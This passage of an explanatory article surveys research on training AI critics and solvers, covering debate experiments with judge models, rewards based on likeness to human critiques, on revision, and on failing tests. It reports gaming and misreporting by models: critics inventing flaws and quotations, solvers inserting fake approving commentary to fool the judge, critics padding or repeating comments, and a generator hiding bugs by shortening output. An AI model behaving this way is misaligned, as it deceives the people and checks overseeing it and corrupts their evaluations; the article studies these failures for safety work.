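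The disputed condition matters for critics even if it was a mistake, because raters face something like it whenever they can't check a comment. CriticGPT's reward model was given the whole question and answer, which is enough to assess many claims about a program's logic. But it could not look up the correct import name for an encryption library, and a rater in a hurry might not either. Such comments can earn reward by sounding plausible, as the arguments about unseen passages did. The repaired experiment suggests that a critic would have less reason to learn to rely on plausibility when the person or model scoring it has the information to tell a real bug from an invented one.

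## Critics trained to convince a judge model: two debate experiments of 2026

In 2026, two teams trained critics with reinforcement learning. A critic earned reward when it persuaded another language model, the judge, to reject a solution to a maths problem, and no person rated the critiques. The critics in both experiments learned to make unfounded attacks. This made the judge's verdicts much worse in one experiment, but a strict word limit kept them accurate in the other.

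Both teams used debate, a game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 for training AI systems whose work people can't easily check. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), researchers often gave a debater the wrong answer to defend. In the 2026 experiments, one model chose its own answer and another attacked it, which is closer to code review.

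### How the game works

The solver reads a maths problem and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique. The judge then reads all three texts and decides whether the final answer is correct.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had the judge give eight separate verdicts on each debate. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the ratings.) The solver's reward was r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. Six verdicts for the solver, for example, gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. They trained a single model in both roles, with a different prompt for each, and kept the judge fixed.

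Unlike CriticGPT's raters, who scored the critique, the judge here rules only on the solution, and the critic gains whatever the solver loses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the solution is correct. If the critic admits this, the judge still rejects the solution 5% of the time, so the critic earns 0.05 on average. If the critic makes up a flaw and the judge believes it 30% of the time, the critic earns 0.30 on average. In the earlier scoring example, a rater who caught a false comment deducted two points. This game has no such deduction, so a lie that fails scores only slightly less than an honest admission does on average.

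When the solution is wrong, the same reward discourages the critic from leaving out a decisive error, since the critic will usually win by pointing out a real flaw that the judge can confirm. But the reward also encourages false accusations whenever the judge might believe them.

### Why a model replaces the rater

In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why the team used a judge model. An AI agent's attempt at one task can run to millions of tokens, and people can't read these attempts fast enough to supply rewards for training. Programs can't replace them for scoring qualities such as good writing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect companies to use their current models to score the next generation, while people design the debate rules and audit the results.

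The solver should be more capable than the judge, just as future systems may be more capable than the people who check them. But the comparison has limits. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and solver have similar architectures and training data, so a gap between people and a much more capable AI might cause different kinds of failure. A frozen judge also can't learn from experience, whereas a rater who has caught a critic lying several times may start to distrust it. And CriticGPT's raters often had a description of an inserted bug, while the judge has to rely on what it can work out or what the debaters tell it.

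The maths problems also differ because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and a solver can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge that spots a mistake in the reasoning may therefore have to solve the problem again. This weakens the usual hope that checking a reported mistake is much easier than finding one.

### Experiment one: a critic that rejects everything

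The first experiment appeared on the forum LessWrong as an update on unfinished research. The debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker model from Meta. They debated problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems.

The team tried two forms of debate. In the short form, the critic replied once to the solution. In the long form, the solver then answered the critique, and the critic made a final statement. For comparison, the team trained one solver on the judge's verdicts without any critic, and another on the true answers.

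The solver's accuracy on unseen problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, solvers trained through debate did better than the one trained without a critic and worse than the one trained on true answers, as the team had predicted.

After the first 50 training steps of the long debate, the judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The team read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, for instance by calling it an incomplete proof. In the long debate, the critic would first agree that the solution seemed correct, then denounce it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

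The team repeated the experiment with the Qwen model as the judge. Its verdicts were almost perfect at the start. Like the Llama judge, it then began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly and less often. With this stronger judge, debate no longer had a clear advantage over training without a critic.

### How the solver could still improve

A solver can learn from a judge that rejects most correct answers because the training algorithm takes several attempts at the same problem and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each. An attempt that scores above this average becomes more probable, even if its score is low.

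In an invented example, 80 of 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 60% of the wrong ones, so 80 of its 100 verdicts are right. Later, the critic's attacks lead the judge to accept only 20% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones, so only 35 of its verdicts are right. But a correct solution still gets an average reward of 0.20, compared with 0.05 for a wrong one, so the solver still has an incentive to get the answer right.

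This only works while the judge can still partly tell correct solutions from wrong ones. If it rejected both equally often, the solver would learn nothing from its verdicts. A solver can learn from relative scores, but a critic that condemned every solution would give little help to a person deciding whether to trust a particular one.

### The team's diagnosis and proposed repairs

The LessWrong team blames two features of the game. The critic is rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, but not for being honest. It also speaks last, so the solver can't answer its final accusations. Because both judges showed the same pattern, the team expects similar problems with other models and tasks under these rules.

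The paper suggests heavily penalising the critic if the solver can show that a critique is unfounded. But if the same weak judge decides whether the solver has shown this, a persuasive critic could still fool it. The penalty would also give the solver a reason to call fair criticism unfounded. The paper also suggests having both debaters submit their final statements at the same time, which would stop the critic from saving its accusations until the solver can't reply. The team had not tested either change and did not know whether new forms of manipulation would replace the old ones.

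The results come from a single random seed, so another run might differ. The team had also worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for training without a critic, which may have favoured debate. It had not yet run a version with a fixed, untrained critic, so it couldn't tell how much training the critic helped the solver. The change in the critic's behaviour is better supported, since the team saw it with both judges and could read it in the transcripts.

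### Experiment two: what the solver did without a critic

Google DeepMind's experiment, which Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, used a larger model and harder problems. A model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash served as both solver and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

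The team first trained the solver on the judge's verdicts without a critic. Its reward kept rising, while its accuracy rose at first and then fell. To track the judge, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the true answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions accepted, TN the number of wrong solutions rejected, FP the number of wrong solutions accepted, and FN the number of correct solutions rejected. The result is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

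For example, suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 72 of them along with 24 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 73% of the time, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 because it accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, 96%. In training without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily as the solver learned to get wrong answers accepted.

It did so partly by inserting commentary that imitated the judge or a critic. This commentary appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial.

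In a printed example, a boss adds nine letters to a pile in numerical order during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver answered 128, assuming that letter 9 would always come first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. The solver added notes in which the critic, called "Bob", found no flaws and the judge found the argument clear. The judge accepted the answer, although no critic had taken part.

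When the team added a real critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks. It still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer.

### The word limit

This result depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

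The team then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The limit applied only to the text the judge saw, so the critic could still reason privately before writing. Training and peak accuracy were similar under all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy remained stable.

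A word limit gives the critic less room to exploit the judge's bias toward length, but it doesn't reward the critic for telling the truth. It also leaves less room to explain a subtle error, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. This might be a bigger problem for code critics, because one program can contain several bugs, while one fatal mistake is enough to reject a maths answer. In the CriticGPT study, the average model critique of tampered code would probably have exceeded even the 150-word limit.

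Kenton and colleagues think that, at least with current models, a critic trained through debate will hack the judge unless developers restrict the players. The two teams therefore agree more about the danger than their headline results suggest.

### What 45% of the gap means

The team compared the highest accuracy that each training method reached on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
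|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on true answers served as an approximate upper limit. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The improvement is therefore about 2 percentage points, which looks larger as a share of the gap because the whole gap is less than 5 points. The share is also uncertain because the figure for true answers comes from a single run. If that run's real accuracy were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak of the two judge-based methods, but warn that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

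They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer training without true answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't stop at the best moment. Debate reduced this problem because the solver's accuracy levelled off after roughly 40% of training instead of declining.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. For debate, the team cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that changes more slowly will take longer to learn to fool the judge. But when the team matched solvers and critics from different points in training, neither seemed to improve much in the later stages. This suggests that training had mostly leveled off, so the slower pace probably doesn't explain all of the stability.

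### Real flaws, nitpicks and capital letters

The critic in the DeepMind experiment learned to make both useful and useless criticisms. It often pointed out steps the solver had skipped or claims the solver hadn't justified. It also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These nitpicks sometimes won a few of the judge's eight verdicts, but rarely a majority.

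In one printed debate, the critic found a real error in the solver's answer. The problem was to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and the solver assumed that a certain quantity could reach its lower bound. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that an equation that had to have three positive solutions would have only one at that bound. The judge never found the right minimum despite several pages of attempts, but it confirmed the critic's objection and rejected the answer.

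In another debate, the solver had correctly found both values of x for which three logarithms formed a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the solver had contradicted itself about the case where the first term is zero. The claim was a bluff, and the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. The default prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. Another prompt told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way with either prompt, because its reward outweighed the instruction to be honest.

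Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend the one-sided role by comparing the critic to a defence attorney, who has to make the best case whether or not the client is innocent. They keep only the solver's first answer after training, so they mostly don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solver improves. But they admit that the critic fell short of even this standard. It used bold text and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for supposedly catastrophic and irrefutable flaws.

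That defence would not apply to a critic like CriticGPT, whose main task is to help people judge answers. A critic that overstates every flaw fails at that task, even if it improves the solver.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluations to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems itself and had to depend more on what the debaters wrote.

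The critic routinely bluffed by inventing quotations from the solver's text or claiming that the solver had misread the problem, with bold text and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. The real errors the critic reported were nearly always copying mistakes, which take little mathematics to notice. The result is worrying for raters who lack the time or knowledge to check a critique, although anyone who can search the solution could expose a false quotation.

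The team then let the solver rebut the critique. The judge's MCC held up best in debates with a rebuttal, less well in debates without one, and worst with no critic. With the rebuttal, the solver's accuracy nearly matched that of debate under the normal judge. The rebuttal may help partly because the solver can point out that it never wrote the words the critic attributed to it.

The solver also resorted to capitals and accusations in its rebuttals, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics. Under the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no improvement, presumably because the short debate already kept the judge's verdicts accurate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found no benefit from rebuttals in debates between untrained models.

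Adding turns may help or hurt depending on who speaks last. In DeepMind's version the solver spoke last, but in the long debate on LessWrong the critic could reply once more, and it used that turn for its worst attacks. Neither team tested this with everything else kept the same.

In a harsher test, the team told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. The solver soon ignored this instruction and learned to solve problems correctly, because that was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge accepted them. The solver still reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate, although the judge's verdicts were worse. As in the LessWrong experiment, the solver's improvement was a poor indicator of the critic's honesty.

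### A critic with access to the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early, so the team checked whether the model was capable of more. It froze a set of solutions and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers in one of two ways:

- **Classifying:** the critic earned reward if its own assessment of the solution was right.
- **Convincing:** the critic earned reward if the judge reached the right verdict after reading what it wrote.

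The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including ones it hadn't trained on. It made only slow progress at convincing the judge, even though it now had a reason to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. The two rewards measure different things, so their values aren't directly comparable, but the critic evidently could recognise errors better than its influence on the judge suggested.

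Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent to learn from or too fixed on its initial answer, but they did not investigate further. A judge whose verdict no critique could change would be a problem for any critic, since a true and clear critique would get no more reward than a false one.

The LessWrong team complained that the critic had no reward for honesty. This test supplied one by rewarding the critic when it led the judge to the correct answer, but the method requires known correct answers and worked slowly in this experiment. It may be easier to train a critic to recognize that a solution is wrong than to explain the error so that a weaker judge accepts it. Saunders and colleagues measured a similar gap between detecting flaws in summaries and stating them.

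For debate to help, the critic still seems to need to know more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a study of debate without training, found that debate helped when the critic classified answers better than the judge did. DeepMind's test suggests that after training, this advantage may still not help the judge.

### Why the two teams reached different conclusions

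Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems before training, and they think this is why the LessWrong team weakened it by limiting each turn to 768 tokens. On the problems Kenton and colleagues used, both the solver and the critic had more left to learn.

A critic can win honestly only when the solution is wrong. If 95 of 100 solutions are correct, an honest critic should win only 5 debates, and it has to attack correct solutions to win more. If 30 are wrong, it has far more chances to earn reward by finding real errors. As the solver improves, real errors become rarer, so a critic that starts out honest may have a growing incentive to invent errors.

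The critics could also write different amounts. A turn of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, compared with at most 150 in DeepMind's main experiment. DeepMind's judge, which could solve about two-thirds of its problems and reasoned at length before ruling, was much stronger than Llama 3.1 8B. When Kenton and colleagues removed their judge's reasoning, their critic also started fabricating. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic in DeepMind's main experiment also spoke last.

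The teams also emphasised different measurements. The LessWrong team mainly measured the solver's accuracy, which rose even though the judge got worse. DeepMind defined reward hacking as a decline in the judge's MCC, so the same result would count as worsening reward hacking regardless of the solver's accuracy.

It is harder to explain why the LessWrong solver kept improving under relentless attacks while DeepMind's solver collapsed when its critic had no word limit. Perhaps DeepMind's judge came to reject everything, which left the solver nothing to learn from, or perhaps the LessWrong run ended before this could happen. Neither team has published enough detail to explain the difference. An experiment that used DeepMind's problems with the weaker Llama judge and varied only the word limit would be more informative than comparing the two results.

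### Does optimising the critic help at all?

Both teams trained the critic along with the solver, on the theory that a stronger critic forces the solver to do better. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested that theory without training any models. It generated many solutions and critiques, then calculated what would happen if the solver and critic each chose their best ones.

For each question, the group sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge gave the probability that each solution was correct after reading each critique. To imitate a player who draws n samples and keeps the best, the group gave the sample ranked k-th from the bottom in a pool of N the probability

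(k / N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that every draw ranks at or below k, and subtracting the second removes the cases in which every draw ranks below k. In a pool of 50, the top sample has a 2% chance of being selected in one draw and about an 18% chance when the best of 10 draws is selected. The critic's samples are ranked in the opposite order, because a lower judge score is better for the critic.

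Suppose a judge scores a correct solution 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 after reading three different critiques of it, and a wrong solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 after reading three critiques of that one. With randomly chosen critiques, the correct solution scores 0.1 higher on average. With the most damaging critique of each, it scores 0.5 higher, because one critique of the wrong solution exposes its error. But if no critique finds the error, choosing the most damaging one only selects the false or vague claim that best persuades the judge.

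Arcadia used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as solver and critic, on 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. When the solver chose its solutions with no critic, its accuracy on the programming problems fell as the judge's approval rose. Adding an untrained critic removed this effect. Letting the critic choose the best of 10 critiques barely changed accuracy further on any of the three kinds of task. A rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with proofs, and optimising the rebuttal added little.

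The effect of a stronger critic varied between questions, which the averages don't show. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped, mainly because it could work out an input on which the code failed. On another problem, even the best critique didn't include a failing input. In it, the critic worked through a supposed example, acknowledged that the code gave the right result, and still claimed that some other case would fail. Optimising the critic made the solver less accurate on that problem.

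The published example of a successful critique contains a mistake. The program was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two arms of length one, the program's formula gave 6, and the critique put the correct answer at 4. The judge's estimate of the chance that the program was correct dropped to zero. The critique was right that the program was wrong, but the correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes 4 more steps on average. A weaker critique had also calculated 6 and called the formula accidentally correct, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In this pair, the judge reached a better verdict by accepting the more definite claim without catching its error.

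Arcadia does not conclude that optimising the critic is useless. Its estimates became noisier as it optimised the critic more, so it could have missed a small benefit. To save money, it also had the debaters write without reasoning first, so a critic often listed several false flaws before a real one, which made the judge suspicious. A follow-up comment on the study suggests averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques as a cheaper way to use extra critiques. This improved accuracy considerably, while picking the most damaging critique usually added little.

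These results conflict with DeepMind's preliminary tests, in which debates with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The results may differ because Arcadia chose solutions separately for each question, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a solver a trick that works on all of them. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver on a fifth of their data, its ability to persuade the judge transferred to new problems more easily than its ability to solve them. A solver could therefore learn to persuade the judge despite a fixed critic during a long training run, even if the same critic was good enough in Arcadia's test.

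## Rewarding a critic without asking whether raters like the critique

CriticGPT earned reward by pleasing raters, and the debate critics earned it by persuading a judge. Developers can instead score a critique by how closely it resembles one a person wrote, by whether the answer improves after revision, or by whether a program can demonstrate the fault it claims. Research teams tried all three in 2025 and 2026, and under each, the critic could still score well with a poor critique.

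### Likeness to a critique that a person wrote

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained critics that read two answers to the same question, write a short critique and choose the better answer. The usual reward for such a critic depends only on the choice, and with two options, a critic can easily choose correctly for a bad reason. In one example, a critic called two answers about the causes of the French Revolution factually correct and chose the better one for its structure. The human annotator had rejected the other answer for its inaccuracies.

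This was common even in strong models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, 26% of its critiques were flawed, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the human critique closely enough, so some of these may have given good reasons that the annotator hadn't mentioned.

To reward better reasons, the team used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which annotators explain their preferences in writing. GPT-5-mini listed the decisive points in the critic's text and in the annotator's explanation, then counted how many matched. The critic received a reward of 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if the resulting similarity score was above 0.5.

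Asking GPT-5-mini directly whether the critique was accurate would have been simpler, but it worked badly. On 49 critiques that the team had labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini agreed with the labels 49% of the time when asked directly and 86% of the time when it compared the decisive points with those in a human critique. (A meta-verifier, a model trained for the job, might do better than a prompted one.)

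### Why recall pays for volume

The team first measured how closely a critique matched the human's by recall, which here means the share of the human's points that the critic also makes. Suppose a person made four points about an answer, one critic makes three comments, and another makes twenty.

| | Comments | Matches | Recall | Precision | Balanced score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short critique | 3 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 0.57 |
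| Long critique | 20 | 3 | 75% | 15% | 0.25 |

The long critique has higher recall even though 17 of its comments match nothing. An extra comment can never lower recall, so a critic rewarded for recall has an incentive to keep guessing. In training, the critic wrote an excessive number of comments, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

Recall with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reader had been the most accurate method in the test on 49 critiques, at 94%. But those critiques came from a critic that had not yet been trained on recall and had no incentive to flood the reader with comments.

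The balanced score in the last column, called F1, combines recall with precision, which here means the share of the critic's comments that match the human's:

F1 = 2 × matches / (critic's comments + human's points)

Every comment now increases the denominator of F1, so adding one raises the score on average only if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1, or above about 29% for the short critique. A critic can still raise its score with some guesses that are more likely wrong than right, but not by adding seventeen wild guesses.

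### The same comment, again and again

Human critiques are expensive, and most of Wang and colleagues' 164,000 training pairs had none, so they trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for those pairs. They kept updating MetaRM as the critic changed, because a frozen version became steadily less accurate during training.

When the team trained the critic for longer with F1 and this learned scorer, it started repeating identical comments. Its outputs became far too long, and its likeness reward rose unreasonably while it chose the right answer less often.

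Wang and colleagues don't explain how repetition raised the score, but GPT-5-mini may have counted every copy of a point as a match. Suppose the critic finds only one of the human's four points. Stating it once gives an F1 of 2 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.4. Stating it four times, with every copy counted, gives 2 × 4 / (4 + 4) = 1. MetaRM, which learns from these scores, could then reward repetition on pairs with no human critique.

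To fix this, the team had GPT-5-mini look for repeated points first and give a score of zero if it found any. This deals with plain copies, but a critic that words the same complaint differently each time might still avoid the zero.

After the repair, the likeness reward helped. Removing it from the training of a 7-billion-parameter critic lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 63.4% to 61.6%. (The paper prints the first figure as 64.8%, but its seven results average 63.4%.) The critiques also became more useful for revision, which is better evidence because that test doesn't depend on resembling anyone's critique. When Gemini 2.5 Pro edited programs by following only the critiques, 87.2% of the results passed the tests of HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from a critic trained only on choices.

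Rewarding a critic for matching human critiques does little to correct omissions. If the critic finds a real bug that the annotator missed, the comment matches nothing and lowers precision. The scoring rules can also penalise a critic for reporting several serious faults. When the human critique identifies a fatal error, that error counts as the human's only point. A critic that reports it along with two other serious faults has one match out of three comments, which gives an F1 of exactly 0.5 and no bonus. The critic would have earned the bonus if it had reported only the fatal error.

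This may do little harm when the task is to choose between two answers, since one decisive reason is enough. But someone repairing a program needs to know about the other two faults as well. Checking whether a critique finds an inserted bug likewise covers only one fault, though CriticGPT's raters could at least give credit for others they recognised.

### Checking a list of separate points

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, object that a single likeness score throws away most of what a human critique contains. Their method starts with a model that has learned from human critiques to list the points a good critique should cover. A second model then marks each point as matched, missing or misstated in the critic's text. With m, u and e for the three counts, the score is

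2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a list has four points and the critic matches two, omits one and misstates one, it scores 4 / (4 + 1 + 2), or about 0.57. Misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it, which discourages bluffing. Repeating a comment doesn't raise the score as long as the second model marks correctly, because each point on the list gets only one mark.

But the formula has no term for comments about anything else. If the critic adds ten invented bugs that concern none of the four points, m, u and e stay the same, and so does the score. The earlier F1 protects better against this kind of padding.

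There is no sign that the critics exploited this much. Their critiques were about as long as those from competing methods. In a test with Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, 17.1% of the critic's correct choices came with an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8% when the team removed the score from the reward. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by agreement with human critiques, so this result is weak evidence about faults that people had missed. When two other models revised answers using the critiques, the answers improved more than with critiques from rival methods.

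Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had human critiques. For the others, the list was a model's guess about what a person would have found important. If the list leaves out a subtle bug, the critic gets no credit for finding it.

### Whether the answer improves after revision

A critique is useful if it leads to a better answer, whether or not raters like it. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics on this principle, mainly using maths problems with known answers. One model, the actor, solves a problem, the critic comments on the solution, and the actor revises it. Training updates only the critic.

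In preliminary experiments on school maths problems, the team tried three rewards:

- **Revised answer:** 1 if the revised answer is correct, otherwise 0.
- **Change:** the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original, so 1 for a repair and −1 for damage.
- **Correction:** 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a correct answer correct, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

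The first two rewards made the critic conservative. It learned to preserve correct answers by encouraging the actor to change nothing, but it got little better at repairing wrong ones. With the correction reward, more wrong answers became right, but the critic became aggressive and didn't learn to leave correct answers unchanged.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are initially correct. If the critic approves an answer, the actor leaves it alone. If the critic objects, the actor fixes 30% of the wrong answers but spoils 20% of the correct ones. The critic's average rewards are as follows.

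| Reward | Approve everything | Object to everything | Object only to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answer | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Change | 0 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| Correction | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

All three rewards are highest for a critic that can tell right from wrong. A critic that can't yet do this can more easily raise its reward by shifting all its verdicts in one direction, towards approval under the first two rewards and towards objection under the third. The first two rewards always rank critiques of the same answer identically, because they differ only by the correctness of that original answer, which the critic can't affect.

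Consistent with this account, Xi and colleagues found that under each reward, the critic got better at judging either correct answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind. They think this happened because the rewards depended on the actor's answers and not on the critic's own verdicts.

A conservative critic of this kind leaves out real errors because criticism is risky when most answers are already correct and the actor sometimes acts on bad advice. Misleading ratings don't cause these omissions.

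### Verdicts first, advice second

Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the actor does next. In the invented example, approving everything would earn 0.70 on average and judging every answer correctly would earn 1, a gap of 0.30, compared with 0.09 under each of the earlier rewards. In the second stage, the critic earns 1 if the revised answer is correct and a further 0.2 if its own verdict was right. A penalty also keeps it close to the model from the first stage, so that it doesn't lose its ability to judge answers.

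The team compared several versions on MATH, the collection of competition problems also used in the LessWrong debate experiment. The critic and actor both started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model. Without a critic, the actor got 36.9% of the problems right.

| Critic's training | Revised answers correct | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of written critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
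| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages, no reward or penalty for verdicts in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Most of the improvement in verdicts comes from simply rewarding them. The second stage alone, which includes a small verdict reward, does nearly as well as the full method. CTRL, an earlier method that rewards only the revision, reached 46.1% on revised answers and 69.3% on verdicts. The first stage mattered more on AQuA, another set of problems, where dropping it lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 53.9%.

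Neither part of the reward depends on whether the critique's explanation is true. A critic could solve the problem itself and tell the actor the answer. It could also point to the wrong step and still prompt the actor to start again and succeed. Both critiques would earn full reward, although a person reading the second would learn something false. If the critic explains a real error that the actor can't repair, it earns only the 0.2 for its verdict.

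The method also needs known answers during training. For code, a developer could use tests instead, but then the critic learns only about faults that the tests catch.

### Whether a program can demonstrate the fault

*RLAC* (2025) describes a critic that has to back up its claim that a program is wrong by proposing one test it expects the program to fail. A generator writes the program, and the critic reads the problem and the program before proposing the test. The test is a single function call or a single piece of text input. The critic doesn't state the correct output.

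An outside check then runs the test on the generator's program and on a reference solution. If the outputs differ or the generator's program crashes, the critic wins. Otherwise, the generator wins. Both models train on the results, so the critic has to keep finding new faults as the generator fixes the old ones.

The critic earns nothing for sounding convincing or for padding, since it gets one test at a time and a program decides whether the test worked. The team used a similar check for short biographies. The critic picked out a false fact, and a checker confirmed that the fact appeared in the sentence the critic had pointed to, then compared it with Wikipedia. DeepMind's debate critic, which learned to invent quotations when its judge was weak, would have failed the first step of this check.

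To test whether the critic needed to keep learning, the team trained one program-writing generator against a critic that received updates and another against a frozen critic. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the generator trained with the learning critic solved 93.3% at the first attempt and the other solved 92.1%, a difference of two problems. Before training, the generator solved 91.5%.

The critics' results differ more. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed an error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The team found that the generator facing the frozen critic had learned to avoid detection by simplifying or shortening its output instead of fixing the bugs. That generator also improved less, so fewer bugs are unlikely to explain the falling rate. Kenton and colleagues likewise concluded from their preliminary debates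 that the critic had to learn alongside the solver.

The frozen critic also produced a misleading result on the biographies. The generator trained against it had a slightly higher share of correct facts than the one trained against the learning critic (82.5% against 81.7%), but it achieved this by stating fewer facts, with about 18 correct per biography instead of 22. The whole method depends on the checker, because when the team replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%.

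### What the check can get wrong

The reference solutions for the programming problems came from a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The team kept only those that did very well on the dataset's existing tests, but GPT-4o had written those tests, and some were faulty.

The generator in the HumanEval comparison started from the same Qwen model. If the generator and the reference misread a problem in the same way, their outputs will match, and the critic gets no reward for a test that would have exposed the mistake. Two good programs can also produce different outputs for an input that the problem never allows, and comparing outputs would then credit the critic with finding a fault when it had only raised a nitpick.

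### Bugs that no short test can show

Many serious faults can't be shown with a single function call. The insecure path check that CriticGPT examined has a weakness involving symbolic links, and demonstrating it requires creating such a link first. A banking program may handle one withdrawal correctly but record the wrong balance when two arrive at once. A server may leak a little memory with every request and crash only after a week.

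Encryption code is even harder to check by comparing outputs. In another of the CriticGPT samples, the code threw away the tag that shows whether anyone has altered a message. The function still returns a normal-looking encrypted message, but if someone later tampers with it, the recipient can't tell. Comparing outputs can also make correct code look wrong, because sound encryption often includes random numbers, and two correct programs will then return different results for the same input.

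A critic trained only on this reward would get no credit for reporting such bugs. It might well stop mentioning them, as CriticGPT stopped reporting kinds of error that were rare among its inserted bugs. Longer tests with their own files, users and timing would cover more cases, but someone has to build them, and a developer still couldn't write a test for a confusing variable name or a design that will be hard to change.

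This reward also doesn't depend on the reasoning about the bug that the RLAC critic writes before the test. A critic can therefore be rewarded for a successful test even if its explanation of the bug is wrong.

### A more favourable report

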